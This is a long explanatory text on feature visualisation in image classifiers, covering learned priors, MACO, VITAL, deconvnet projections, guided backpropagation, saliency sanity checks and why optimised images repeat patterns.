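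All these remedies use simple rules about natural images and mainly improve local properties such as smoothness. Nguyen and colleagues note that a picture for "bell pepper" may still show scattered pieces of pepper instead of a whole one. A learned prior replaces the rules with a model trained on real photographs.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues did this with an image generator in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016). They took the 4,096 activations of CaffeNet's first fully connected layer as a compressed code for a photograph, and trained a generator G to turn such codes back into realistic images. To visualise a unit, they searched for the best code h instead of the best pixels:

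h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − R(h)]

The gradient passes through the network under study and then the generator to reach the code. A change to the code alters many pixels together, so the image stays coherent. R(h) is a weak L2 penalty, and the method also clips the code to keep it in a realistic range.

The resulting images had more natural colours and better overall structure than those of earlier methods. But they were less varied, and resembled the validation photographs that activated each unit most. The method can show only what the generator can produce, and it may be unclear whether a visible detail comes from the generator or the unit.

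Nguyen and colleagues describe two tests in which the generator produced something other than the expected picture. In the first, they trained a classifier on photographs with rearranged colour channels, and the optimised images had the same wrong colours. In the second, they searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch" and obtained branches without birds. The network also gave that caption to a real photograph after they had edited the bird out. These tests show that a learned prior can still reveal unexpected behaviour, but they do not establish the source of each detail in other pictures. A prior trained on photographs also complicates any comparison between the optimised image and the nearest training image.

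### What a strong prior can import

*Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum from optimisation with no regulariser, which gives adversarial noise, to real dataset images, which look natural but contain things that merely accompany the feature. Methods closer to real images produce less noise, but their pictures are more likely to contain something the unit does not respond to.

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) show why optimised images have strange colours before trying to correct them. They shuffled the colour channels of a photograph, then optimised each result to match the original's activations in AlexNet's last pooling layer. The six images they display have completely different colours, yet their activations differ from the original's by less than 1%. The activations in that layer therefore carry very little information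 about the overall colours.

Wei and colleagues then added a term that pulls each small patch of the image towards a similar patch from real photographs:

R(x) = λ₁‖x‖² + λ₂‖∇x‖² + λ₃ Σₚ ‖xₚ − dₚ‖²

The first term is the L2 penalty, and the second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In the third, xₚ is a patch of the optimised image and dₚ is its nearest match in a database, after both are normalised for brightness and contrast. The procedure alternates between finding the matches and updating the image. *Feature Visualization* describes the database as patches from the training data, but for pictures of a class, Wei and colleagues used validation photographs of that class.

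The new images had natural colours. In a test on 100 photographs, Wei and colleagues reconstructed each image from its pooling-layer activations and measured the relative distance from the original. The distance was 0.32 with the patch term, compared with 0.51 for an earlier method starting from noise and 0.45 for that earlier method starting from the patch database.

Colours taken from the patches clearly improve a restored photograph, but they are more ambiguous as evidence about a unit, because other colours would have produced almost the same activations. A natural orange in a picture of the class "orange" may come from the patches, so it does not show that the class unit depends on that colour.

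### MACO: fixing the strength of each frequency

The 2017 recipe worked less well on later networks. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer. On average, these had much more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. The team had not seen this in older networks such as VGG, and suspects that boosting the low frequencies is no longer enough in very deep networks. Uneven overlap between filter windows cannot be the main cause here, because the patches of a standard vision transformer do not overlap.

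Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), keeps high frequencies at a natural level by force. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes and F⁻¹ converts the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues optimised phase because psychological experiments show that people recognise objects mainly by phase. At each of its 256 steps, the method adds slight random noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image.

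Across 500 class images for each of three networks, MACO scored between 1,097 and 1,473 for distance from real images of the class, where lower is better, while the 2017 recipe scored between 1,815 and 1,837. Six other classifiers were also tested on the images. For those made from FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the classifiers recognised the intended class in 64–96% of MACO's images and 25–61% of the older recipe's. In a test with 174 people, MACO's images also helped more with predicting a network's responses.

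Another experiment on FlexiViT found a trade-off between realism and activation. Full MACO reached an average logit of 5.12. When Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise, the logit rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real ones. Their FID, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images, rose from 211 to about 325.

MACO needs no trained image generator, but it still assumes that an average photograph has the right strength at every frequency. A unit that responds to an unusually fine or regular texture may need a different spectrum. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation.

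### VITAL: matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of maximising the target activation. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the patches of training images that activate it most.

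VITAL compares distributions of activations by sorting them. Suppose a channel has the activations 0, 5, 1 and 4 for the current image, and the average sorted values for the references are 0, 0, 1 and 6. The method matches values by rank, so the targets for the current activations are 0, 6, 0 and 1. It then reduces the mean squared difference, which starts at 2.75. Meeting these targets would leave one large activation instead of two, which discourages repeated patterns unless the references contain them too.

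The references may also share a background, such as grass behind many of the birds. To remove it, VITAL can multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. VITAL also keeps weak L2 and total-variation penalties.

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, MACO and DeepInversion, which combines the class logit with statistics of the network's activations. They tested whether the network recognised its own images, and whether CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, could identify the class. The results for the convnet ResNet50 were:

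| Images | ResNet50 identifies the class | CLIP identifies the class | FID (lower is closer to real images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

VITAL also scored best in a study with 58 people. Its images are much easier to recognise, but this is partly because of the reference photographs. Matching the activations of real photographs should improve the FID almost by design, and Görgün and colleagues accept that this score favours their objective. The CLIP test is more independent, but an image can pass it by resembling photographs of the class, including parts that the unit ignores. The contribution estimates reduce this problem only as far as they are accurate.

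The results of such tests also depend heavily on the setup. MACO scored low in this test, but in experiments by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised 82–97% of its images from a related network, ResNetV2. The two studies used different networks and image sizes, so neither figure is a general success rate for the method.

### A soft constraint on natural images

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image. The image with the highest score may be very atypical, even if the score includes a penalty for unnatural images. Similarly, if a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

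They look instead for a whole distribution of images, q, that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p, while reaching a required average activation m:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to E_q[s(x)] ≥ m

Here s(x) is the activation, and the KL divergence measures how far q departs from p. The constraint is "soft" because only the average has to reach m, so individual images may fall below it. The solution is:

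q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. When β is 0, q is the distribution of ordinary images, and a larger β gives more weight to images that excite the feature.

Suppose a photograph has a natural probability of 0.01 and an activation of 3, while a noise pattern has a probability of one in a billion and an activation of 10. Plain gradient ascent maximises only activation, so the noise would score higher. Under q with β = 1, the photograph is about 9,000 times as probable as the noise, but with β = 3 the noise is about 130 times as probable as the photograph. The method therefore still has to balance activation against realism, through the choice of β.

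Zhou and colleagues draw images from q using a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step they estimate the finished image and shift the current one in the direction that raises the feature's activation. They call this procedure EnergyDPS.

A test on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, compared EnergyDPS with other methods, each adjusted to reach similar activations. The mean activation was 16.2 for EnergyDPS and 16.5 for MACO. EnergyDPS scored higher than MACO on two automatic measures of image quality, QualiCLIP (0.58 against 0.42) and NRQM (6.78 against 4.49). DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through text prompts, scored lowest on QualiCLIP (0.33) but almost equalled EnergyDPS on NRQM (6.75). Four raters who did not know which method had made each image gave EnergyDPS 2.92 out of 4 for clarity and MACO 1.92.

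Matching the activations makes the comparison fairer, because EnergyDPS's clearer pictures did not come from exciting the features much less. But a diffusion model will tend to score well on image quality whatever feature guides it, and it can add natural-looking details that the feature does not require. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than direct optimisation.

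## How do Zeiler and Fergus project a response back onto an image?

Zeiler and Fergus ran a real photograph through the network, picked one activation and traced it back, layer by layer, to the pixels that produced it. The resulting picture, called a *deconvnet projection*, looks like a fragment of the photograph with some structures emphasised and others missing. Activation maximisation, by contrast, builds an image from scratch and relies on regularisers to keep it from turning into noise.

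Zeiler had helped develop the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, a few years earlier as a way of learning features without labels. In this later work, it applies the filters of a trained convnet in reverse, from a chosen layer down to the image, and does no learning itself.

### The procedure step by step

1. Run the photograph forward through the convnet. At every max-pooling step, record which position in each window held the largest number. These records are the *switches*.
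2. Choose one activation in the layer under study and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU.
5. Filter: apply the transposed filters, which are the layer's own filters flipped vertically and horizontally. This gives a rough reconstruction of the layer below.
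6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each lower layer until the reconstruction reaches the pixels. Layers without pooling skip step 3.

Max pooling is not exactly invertible, because the switches record the position of the largest value in each pooling region but not the other values. Zeiler and Fergus rectify the reconstructed maps so that, like the convnet's feature maps after a ReLU, they contain no negative values.

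In a made-up example, applying the edge filter (1, −1) to the row of pixels (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5) gives the responses −0.7, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 0.8, 0 and 0.1. Max pooling over windows of two keeps 0.8 from the first window and 0.1 from the second. Both came from the right-hand position, so both switches record "right".

To project the 0.8, we set the 0.1 to zero and unpool (0.8, 0). The switch places the 0.8 on the right of its window, which gives (0, 0.8, 0, 0). Rectifying leaves this unchanged. The transposed filter then adds 0.8 × (1, −1) at the second and third pixels, which produced the response. The projection is (0, 0.8, −0.8, 0, 0). It shows a bright pixel next to a dark one, where the row drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

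If the row had been (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.5), the pooled activations would still have been 0.8 and 0.1. But the first switch would have recorded "left", and the projection would have been (0.8, −0.8, 0, 0, 0). The activation is the same in both cases, so the two projections differ only because of the switches.

Rectifying the projected signal affects the pictures produced for units in deeper layers. If a second-layer unit has a weight of 2 on one first-layer map and −3 on another, projecting an activation of 1 sends 2 to the first map and −3 to the second. The ReLU then turns the −3 into zero, so the picture leaves out the pattern that would have lowered the unit's activation.

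A projection is a reconstruction from one real image. The procedure involves no random draws and no model of which images are probable, so a projection differs from the samples that Erhan and colleagues drew from a deep belief net. It is also not an optimum, because the procedure does not check whether the finished picture would excite the unit or search for one that would excite it more.

### Nine projections for each feature map

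Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to an eight-layer convnet similar to AlexNet, with five convolutional layers. They trained it on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. Then they randomly selected feature maps from layers 2 to 5 and found the nine strongest activations of each map across the held-out validation images. They projected each activation separately and displayed the nine projections beside the image patches they came from.

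Zeiler and Fergus showed nine projections for each feature map, rather than one, to show how much the pattern that excites it can vary. They criticised activation maximisation on the same grounds, saying it gives no information about a unit's invariances.

The patterns grew more complex with depth. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had maps for textures, such as mesh, and one for printed text. Many maps in layer 4 were specific to a kind of object, such as dog faces or birds' legs. Layer 5 maps responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in various poses.

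For most of these maps, a viewer could guess the feature from the photographs alone. The nine patches for one layer 5 map, however, showed foreground objects that seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass behind them. This is the best example of what a projection can add to top-activating images.

Zeiler and Fergus also used projections to follow the features during training, projecting each feature map's strongest activation across all the training images. The lower layers settled within a few passes through the training set, while the upper layers took 40 to 50. Sometimes a map's projection changed abruptly because a different training image had begun to produce the strongest activation.

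### Using the pictures to redesign a network

They then examined AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies but few in between. The projections from its second layer contained aliasing artefacts, which are false patterns caused by sampling an image too coarsely. With AlexNet's four-pixel stride, a stripe pattern that repeats every four pixels looks the same at every filter position and is indistinguishable from a uniform area.

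Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. The artefacts disappeared from the second-layer projections, and the error on the validation images fell:

| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as its developers reported | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet, as Zeiler and Fergus replicated it | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| New design | 38.4% | 16.5% |
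| New design with more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's highest-ranked label is wrong. The fair comparison is between the replication and the new design, because the same team trained both. The new design's top-1 error was 2.1 percentage points lower than the replication's, and its top-5 error was 1.6 points lower.

The smaller filters and stride in the first layer may not account for all of this improvement. The new network also used a stride of 2 in its second layer and restored many connections in layers 3 to 5, which AlexNet's developers had left out when they split their network across two graphics cards. The last row of the table shows that adding filters, a change not based on any of the pictures, lowered the top-1 error by another 0.9 points. The projections helped to find a real flaw, but the experiment does not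 measure how much of the improvement came from fixing it.

### Covering the highlighted region

To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the total activation of one layer-5 feature map at each position. They chose the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If the projection shows what activates the map, covering the part of the photograph that appears in the projection should reduce the activation.

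In the three photographs Zeiler and Fergus present, covering the region shown in the projection reduced the feature map's activity. In the first, that region was the face of a Pomeranian dog. Covering the face also reduced the probability of the correct class, and the network's top prediction changed to "tennis ball", since there was a ball in the picture.

The other two photographs show that a network's strongest feature may not be the one that decides the class. For a car, the strongest layer-5 map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a photograph of people with a dog, the strongest map responded to the human faces, while the probability of the correct class depended on the dog.

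Zeiler and Fergus thought this test validated their other visualisations, but three examples without summary figures are weak evidence. The test also concerns only location, so a projection could show the right region of a photograph and still mislead viewers about which details in it excite the unit.

### Networks without max pooling

In the same year, Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that a deconvnet performs almost the same calculation as backpropagation. Both pass a signal back through flipped filters, and at a max-pooling step both send it only to the position that held the largest number. They differ at the ReLU, where backpropagation lets the signal through if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass, while a deconvnet lets it through if the signal itself is positive.

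Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, tested the deconvnet on a network with no max pooling. The network shrank its feature maps with larger-stride convolutions instead, and its top-1 error on ImageNet was 41.2%, close to AlexNet's. Such a network has no switches, so the deconvnet can make a projection without a photograph.

This worked for the first three layers, where each filter gave a clear pattern, but in higher layers it produced no recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues explained that a lower-layer unit responds to roughly one pattern, which can be reconstructed from the weights alone, while a higher-layer unit responds to many different images that no single picture can represent. Getting a sensible picture of a higher-layer unit therefore requires a particular photograph as input.

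They therefore proposed *guided backpropagation*, which combines both rules at the ReLU. A signal passes only if it is positive and the unit's input was positive too. The following made-up numbers show how the three methods treat four units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU on the way up | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal arriving on the way down | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
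| Backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deconvnet passes a signal back through unit B, although B was inactive for this photograph. Guided backpropagation uses the record of which units were active to block this signal. That record replaces the switches as a source of information about the photograph.

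Guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures of the higher layers with or without switches. To make the comparison fairer to the deconvnet, Springenberg and colleagues added max pooling to their trained network, but the deconvnet's pictures were still much worse. They acknowledged that adding the pooling after training might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage. Guided backpropagation also gave cleaner pictures in CaffeNet, which was trained with max pooling.

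### Does the picture depend on the chosen unit?

The failure without switches suggests that much of the structure in a deep projection comes from the photograph. This is hard to notice in the usual procedure, because the photograph is one that excites the unit strongly, so its content already reflects what the unit responds to. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi separated the photograph's influence from the unit's by keeping the switches from one photograph and changing the unit.

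Mahendran and Vedaldi used AlexNet to project back the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the layer's units. The resulting deconvnet pictures barely differed for the last pooling layer, which sits directly above the fifth convolutional layer, and differed even less for the final layer of class scores. They concluded that the pictures depend mainly on the information saved from the forward pass and are poor at characterising individual units, especially deep ones.

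They also measured how much of a photograph can be recovered from the saved information, by training networks to reconstruct photographs from a layer's activations together with either the switches or a record of which ReLUs were active. The error was 36% lower with the switches, so the switches alone contain much of the image's layout.

A third experiment used projections of the top-scoring class unit to separate the main object from its background in 4,276 photographs. With AlexNet, the deconvnet's results were correct for 75.9% of pixels, compared with 79.0% for a fixed blur in the middle of the frame, which ignores the photograph's content, and 82.8% for the plain gradient. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines was 48.3% for the deconvnet, 46.3% for the blur and 57.1% for the gradient.

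Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain the network that Zeiler and Fergus had trained, so they used a different one. Their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones, and they suspected that the change of network was the reason. They also noted that activation maximisation does not need a carefully selected photograph, because it starts from noise and the switches change as the image does.

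### Why a projection can recover the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why the photograph is so clearly visible in the projection. They first analysed a small convnet with random weights, so no structure in the projection could come from learning.

The last step of a projection, down to the pixels, adds up copies of the first-layer filters. Suppose a patch of two pixels is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two respond positively, and their sum is (2, 0), which is twice the patch. For the patch (0, 1), the filters (1, 1) and (−1, 1) respond positively, and their sum is (0, 2). Adding up the filters that responded positively therefore reproduces the patch at twice the strength, even though the filters are untrained. With random filters,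 the match is approximate and improves as the number of filters grows.

Guided backpropagation does this directly by blocking filters that did not respond. A deconvnet without max pooling adds filters whether or not they responded. In the illustration, all four would cancel to (0, 0), and with random filters they leave noise. With max pooling, a switch nearly always records a position where the filter's response was positive, so the deconvnet again adds up mostly filters that responded, and the photograph reappears. The recovery is less exact than with guided backpropagation, which may explain the odd texture in many deconvnet pictures.

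Experiments with a photograph of a tabby cat agreed with the theory. In a network with 256 random filters, the deconvnet produced noise, but adding max pooling made the cat recognisable. In a version of VGG-16 with random weights, a much deeper convnet with max pooling, the deconvnet reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

A trained VGG-16 gave only a partial copy. Nie and colleagues explain that trained filters do not respond to many patches, such as those without edges, so those patches are missing from the picture. The parts that remained hardly depended on which class score they projected. For each of 10,000 photographs, they projected the scores of two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the resulting pictures, which was far smaller for the deconvnet than for the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified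 it as a busby, a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient picture greatly but left the deconvnet picture almost the same.

These tests concern class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus projected convolutional feature maps. The explanation for the trained network also relies on its first fully connected layer, whose units had such similar sets of weights that their projections were nearly the same. Feature maps in lower layers may differ more from one another. The closest evidence is Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiment on AlexNet's last pooling layer, where the projection also depended little on which unit was chosen.

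### Randomising the weights

Another way to test a visualisation is to replace a trained network's weights with random ones and see whether the picture changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this from the top layer downwards in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Their experiment tested guided backpropagation, though people often cite the result against deconvnets.

Adebayo and colleagues reported that the pictures from guided backpropagation did not change however many layers they randomised, while those from the plain gradient did. The guided-backpropagation pictures also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The guided-backpropagation pictures changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit, so a viewer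 could easily have mistaken them for sensible explanations.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in the code for the first test that kept the pictures identical even when the early layers were random. Guided backpropagation therefore depends more on the weights than the original figures suggest. However, the repeated test still showed that its pictures don't depend on the weights of the later layers.

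Sixt and colleagues included the deconvnet in their own tests, and it failed in the same way. For 200 validation photographs, they compared each method's picture for the correct class with its picture for a random class, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. The pairs scored very close to 1 for the methods that failed and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, counter that the choice of photographs may decide the outcome of a sanity check. If an image contains one centred object, a good picture highlights that object, and so may a picture from a network with random weights. The two pictures will then match even if the method does respond to the weights.

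Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the part of the image that matters is known. In one, each image contained a digit and often a geometric shape, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In another task, each image showed two small photographs side by side, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that photograph for the trained network, but highlighted both for a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. They did not test the deconvnet, so their result does not show whether the same is true of it.

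Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to the maps from a new image classifier and reports that they change substantially when the weights change.

### What still holds for feature maps

The criticism is weakest for the early layers. Springenberg and colleagues obtained clear patterns for their first three layers without using a photograph, so those patterns could only have come from the weights and the chosen unit. The aliasing that led Zeiler and Fergus to redesign AlexNet was in its second layer, and the new network's lower error does not depend on how anyone interprets a projection.

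For the deeper layers, the nine photographs are more reliable than the projections. Zeiler and Fergus selected the photographs by activation alone, so the finding that a layer-4 map responds most strongly to dog faces would hold even if the projections were meaningless.

The grass map is harder to judge because the projection gave Zeiler and Fergus information that the photographs did not. A full copy of each patch would have included the foreground objects, so the projection must have filtered them out. But the filtering might be common to many units in the layer, in which case the grass would also stand out in projections of other maps. One could check this by projecting a different layer-5 map from the same nine patches. A more direct test is to cover the grass with a grey square and measure the map's activation, then do the same with the foreground objects. This test avoids the weakness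 that Sixt and colleagues describe because it sends no signal backwards through the network.

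## Why do the images repeat the same pattern across the frame?

An optimised image often shows many copies of one eye, texture or object part, in no fixed positions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, give the example of ImageNet's "beacon" class. A typical training photograph shows a single lighthouse, but several earlier methods produced images with many lighthouses or pieces of them. For "ostrich", such methods may produce several heads and no bodies.

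Much of this repetition follows from the quantity that gradient ascent maximises, and a filter with two weights is enough to show why.

### From equivariance to invariance

Convolution is translation equivariant: shifting the image shifts the feature map by the same amount. If A(x) is the feature map for image x, and T shifts an image by t positions, then:

A(Tx)(u) = A(x)(u − t)

The channel objective adds up the feature map over all positions u:

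S(x) = Σᵤ A(x)(u)

The shifted map contains the same numbers in different places, and their order does not affect the sum. So S(Tx) = S(x), which makes the sum translation *invariant*. If an image gives the highest possible sum, every shifted copy of it does too. The objective therefore does not fix the pattern's position, which depends on the random starting image.

### Why a sum rewards extra copies

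The edge filter (1, −1), followed by a ReLU, fits in five positions on a row of six pixels with values between 0 and 1. The input 1,0,0,0,0,0 gives the feature map 1,0,0,0,0, which adds up to 1. The input 1,0,1,0,1,0 gives the map 1,0,1,0,1, which adds up to 3.

No input can score more than 3. Two neighbouring windows share a pixel that would have to be dark for the first and bright for the second, so together they can add at most 1 to the score. The highest-scoring image therefore contains as many edges as the row can hold.

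Other objectives score the same inputs differently:

| Objective | 1,0,0,0,0,0 | 0,0,1,0,0,0 | 1,0,1,0,1,0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all positions | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Maximum over all positions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third position only | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum is also translation invariant, but adding a second or third edge does not increase it. The pattern therefore repeats because the objective is a sum, which grows with each added edge, while invariance alone explains why the pattern has no fixed place. If the objective is the response at the third position only, gradient ascent changes just the third and fourth pixels.

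*Probing the Probes* (2025) draws a similar distinction for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations. Averaging a feature map and taking its maximum both ignore position, but if the map outlines an object, the average grows with the object's size while the maximum stays the same. The channel objective can therefore reward one large patch of texture as well as many small copies.

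Gradient ascent seldom finds the perfect arrangement. Suppose the row starts as 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2. The first, second and fifth windows are active, so the gradient of the sum brightens pixels 1 and 5, darkens pixels 3 and 6, and leaves the other two unchanged. The search stops at 1, 0.4, 0, 0.5, 1, 0, with a score of 2. The row now has one gradual edge and one sharp edge, both grown from slight differences in the starting noise. If the objective were the maximum instead of the sum, only the fifth window would have received a gradient, and only the last two pixels would have changed.

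Repeating a pattern can still raise the total score when the norm of the image is fixed, as it was by Erhan and colleagues. With a norm of 1, a single edge of brightness 1 scores 1, while three edges of brightness 0.58 score 1.73 in total. But if the unit has a bias of −0.6, the single edge scores 0.4 and the three weaker ones score zero. How strongly the sum favours repetition therefore also depends on the unit and the constraint.

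### Strides, borders and large receptive fields

The derivation is exact only for a filter that moves one pixel at a time, away from the borders. If the edge filter moves two pixels at a time, its windows cover pixels 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6. The input 1,0,1,0,1,0 still scores 3, but shifting it by one pixel to 0,1,0,1,0,1 lowers the score to 0. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) calls it a misconception that modern convnets are translation equivariant. Convolution and pooling without strides are equivariant, ignoring the edges. In AlexNet, the strides multiply to 16 by the fifth convolutional layer, so that layer's feature maps shift exactly only when the input shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels.

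Borders also give a network information about position. Many convnets pad the image with zeros so filters can reach the edge. On a uniformly white row, the edge filter gives 0 everywhere except at the right-hand border, where it compares a white pixel with a padded zero. A later layer can use that response to locate the edge of the frame. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) argues that convolutional layers can exploit absolute location.

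These effects are small for units with small receptive fields and large for deep units. In *Node Specificity in Convolutional Deep Nets Depends on Receptive Field Position*, Zipser (2015) trained the convnet GoogLeNet on 869 ImageNet categories of people and clothing, then optimised images for a unit at single positions and for the whole channel. A low-layer unit gave essentially the same pattern at three different positions, as expected from the derivation.

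Visualising a unit with a larger receptive field produced a torso at one position, a large face at another, and a face turned sideways with two small figures behind it at a third. Zipser explains that a large receptive field placed off-centre extends beyond the image, so the unit receives only part of its usual input.

For a still higher unit, the single-position images were crowded with facial features, but the whole-channel images showed only one or two clear faces. This is probably because extra copies of a face add to the channel's summed activation only if they fit side by side. When the receptive field covers most of the frame, neighbouring positions depend largely on the same pixels, and one well-placed face may excite more of them than several cramped ones. Zipser shows only a few units from one network, so it is unclear how common this is.

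### Pooling, random shifts and class units

Max pooling discards the exact location of the largest activation in each window, which helps explain why the parts in an optimised image fit together so loosely. A unit that responds to an eye above a beak will often respond just as strongly if the eye moves by a few pixels, and each further pooling layer allows a larger movement. Extra copies within a window do not increase the pooled output, because max pooling keeps only the largest activation.

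Many methods randomly shift the image as a regulariser, which makes the objective even more invariant to the pattern's position. In the example with a stride of two, 1,0,1,0,1,0 scores 3 and 0,1,0,1,0,1 scores 0. If the procedure randomly shifts the row by zero or one pixel, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, both inputs score 1.5 on average, so the average score no longer depends on the alignment.

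Random shifts can cause some repetition even when the objective targets a single position. By equivariance, shifting the image and reading one neuron gives the same activation as reading a neighbouring neuron on the unshifted image. Averaging one neuron's activation over many shifts is therefore the same as averaging the feature map over nearby positions. The shifts in the *Feature Visualization* recipe are large enough to leave room for several copies of a small pattern.

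Repeated parts can also increase the activation of a class unit. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a gradient step for "ostrich" both strengthens the ostriches already in the image and starts new fragments elsewhere. The same gradient contains both changes, and the procedure cannot separate them.

In networks such as ResNet50, the last step before the logits averages each feature map over all positions. The logit of class c is then:

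S_c = Σₖ w_ck × mean(Aₖ) + b_c

Here Aₖ is the map of channel k, w_ck is its weight for the class and b_c is the bias. This is a weighted sum of channel objectives, so the earlier argument applies to every channel with a positive weight.

AlexNet has fully connected layers instead, with a separate weight for each position in the last feature maps, so nothing makes its logits independent of position. But the training photographs show ostriches in many parts of the frame, and an ostrich head may end up with a positive weight in all of them. If the weights for a head on the left, in the middle and on the right were 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5 (made-up numbers), one head in the middle would add 0.8 to the logit, and adding a head on each side would raise that to 1.8.

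*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that some position information survives averaging because convnets encode it in which channels respond. For instance, one channel might respond to wheels mostly on the left of the frame and another to wheels mostly on the right.

### Shifting, scaling and rotating photographs

Zeiler and Fergus measured how far their trained network tolerates such changes in real photographs. They shifted five images vertically, rescaled them and rotated them, each by varying amounts. They then computed the distance between each version's activations and the original's in the first layer and in layer 7, near the top. They also recorded the probability the network assigned to the correct class.

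Small changes to the image strongly affected the first layer but had a much weaker effect on layer 7, where the distance grew roughly in proportion to the shift or the change in scale. The network's output was stable under shifting and scaling, but generally not under rotation, except for objects with rotational symmetry, such as an entertainment centre.

The large effect on the first layer is compatible with equivariance. If an edge moves by one pixel, its feature map might change from 1,0,0,0,0 to 0,1,0,0,0. The two maps contain the same numbers but are far apart when compared position by position.

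The stability of the output may come more from training than from the convolutional design. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) compared architectures and found that the most important factor in invariance to shifts was data augmentation, the addition of altered copies of the training images. The number of pooling layers and the filter size had only a secondary effect. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network on several crops and mirror images of each photograph but do not mention rotated copies, which fits the pattern they found. Their test used only five images, so it can illustrate the tendency but not measure its size.

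For class images, this stability means that an object can raise the logit in many places and at several sizes, so an optimised image may combine large and small versions of the same object.

### What repetition is evidence of

Several eyes in an optimised image are weak evidence that the unit needs several eyes. The edge filter in the worked example detects one edge, and its optimised image contains three only because the objective adds up the responses at different positions. One can check for this effect by comparing the highest value in the feature map for the repeated image with the highest value for a single copy. If they are equal, as they are for the edge filter, the extra copies did not make any one neuron respond more strongly.

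Images from different layers also suggest that the objective affects repetition. When Nguyen and colleagues visualised convolutional units in frames the size of their receptive fields, the images often showed a single centred object. Images for units in fully connected layers, which take input from the whole frame, were more likely to contain several objects. The layers also differ in what they have learned, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the frame.

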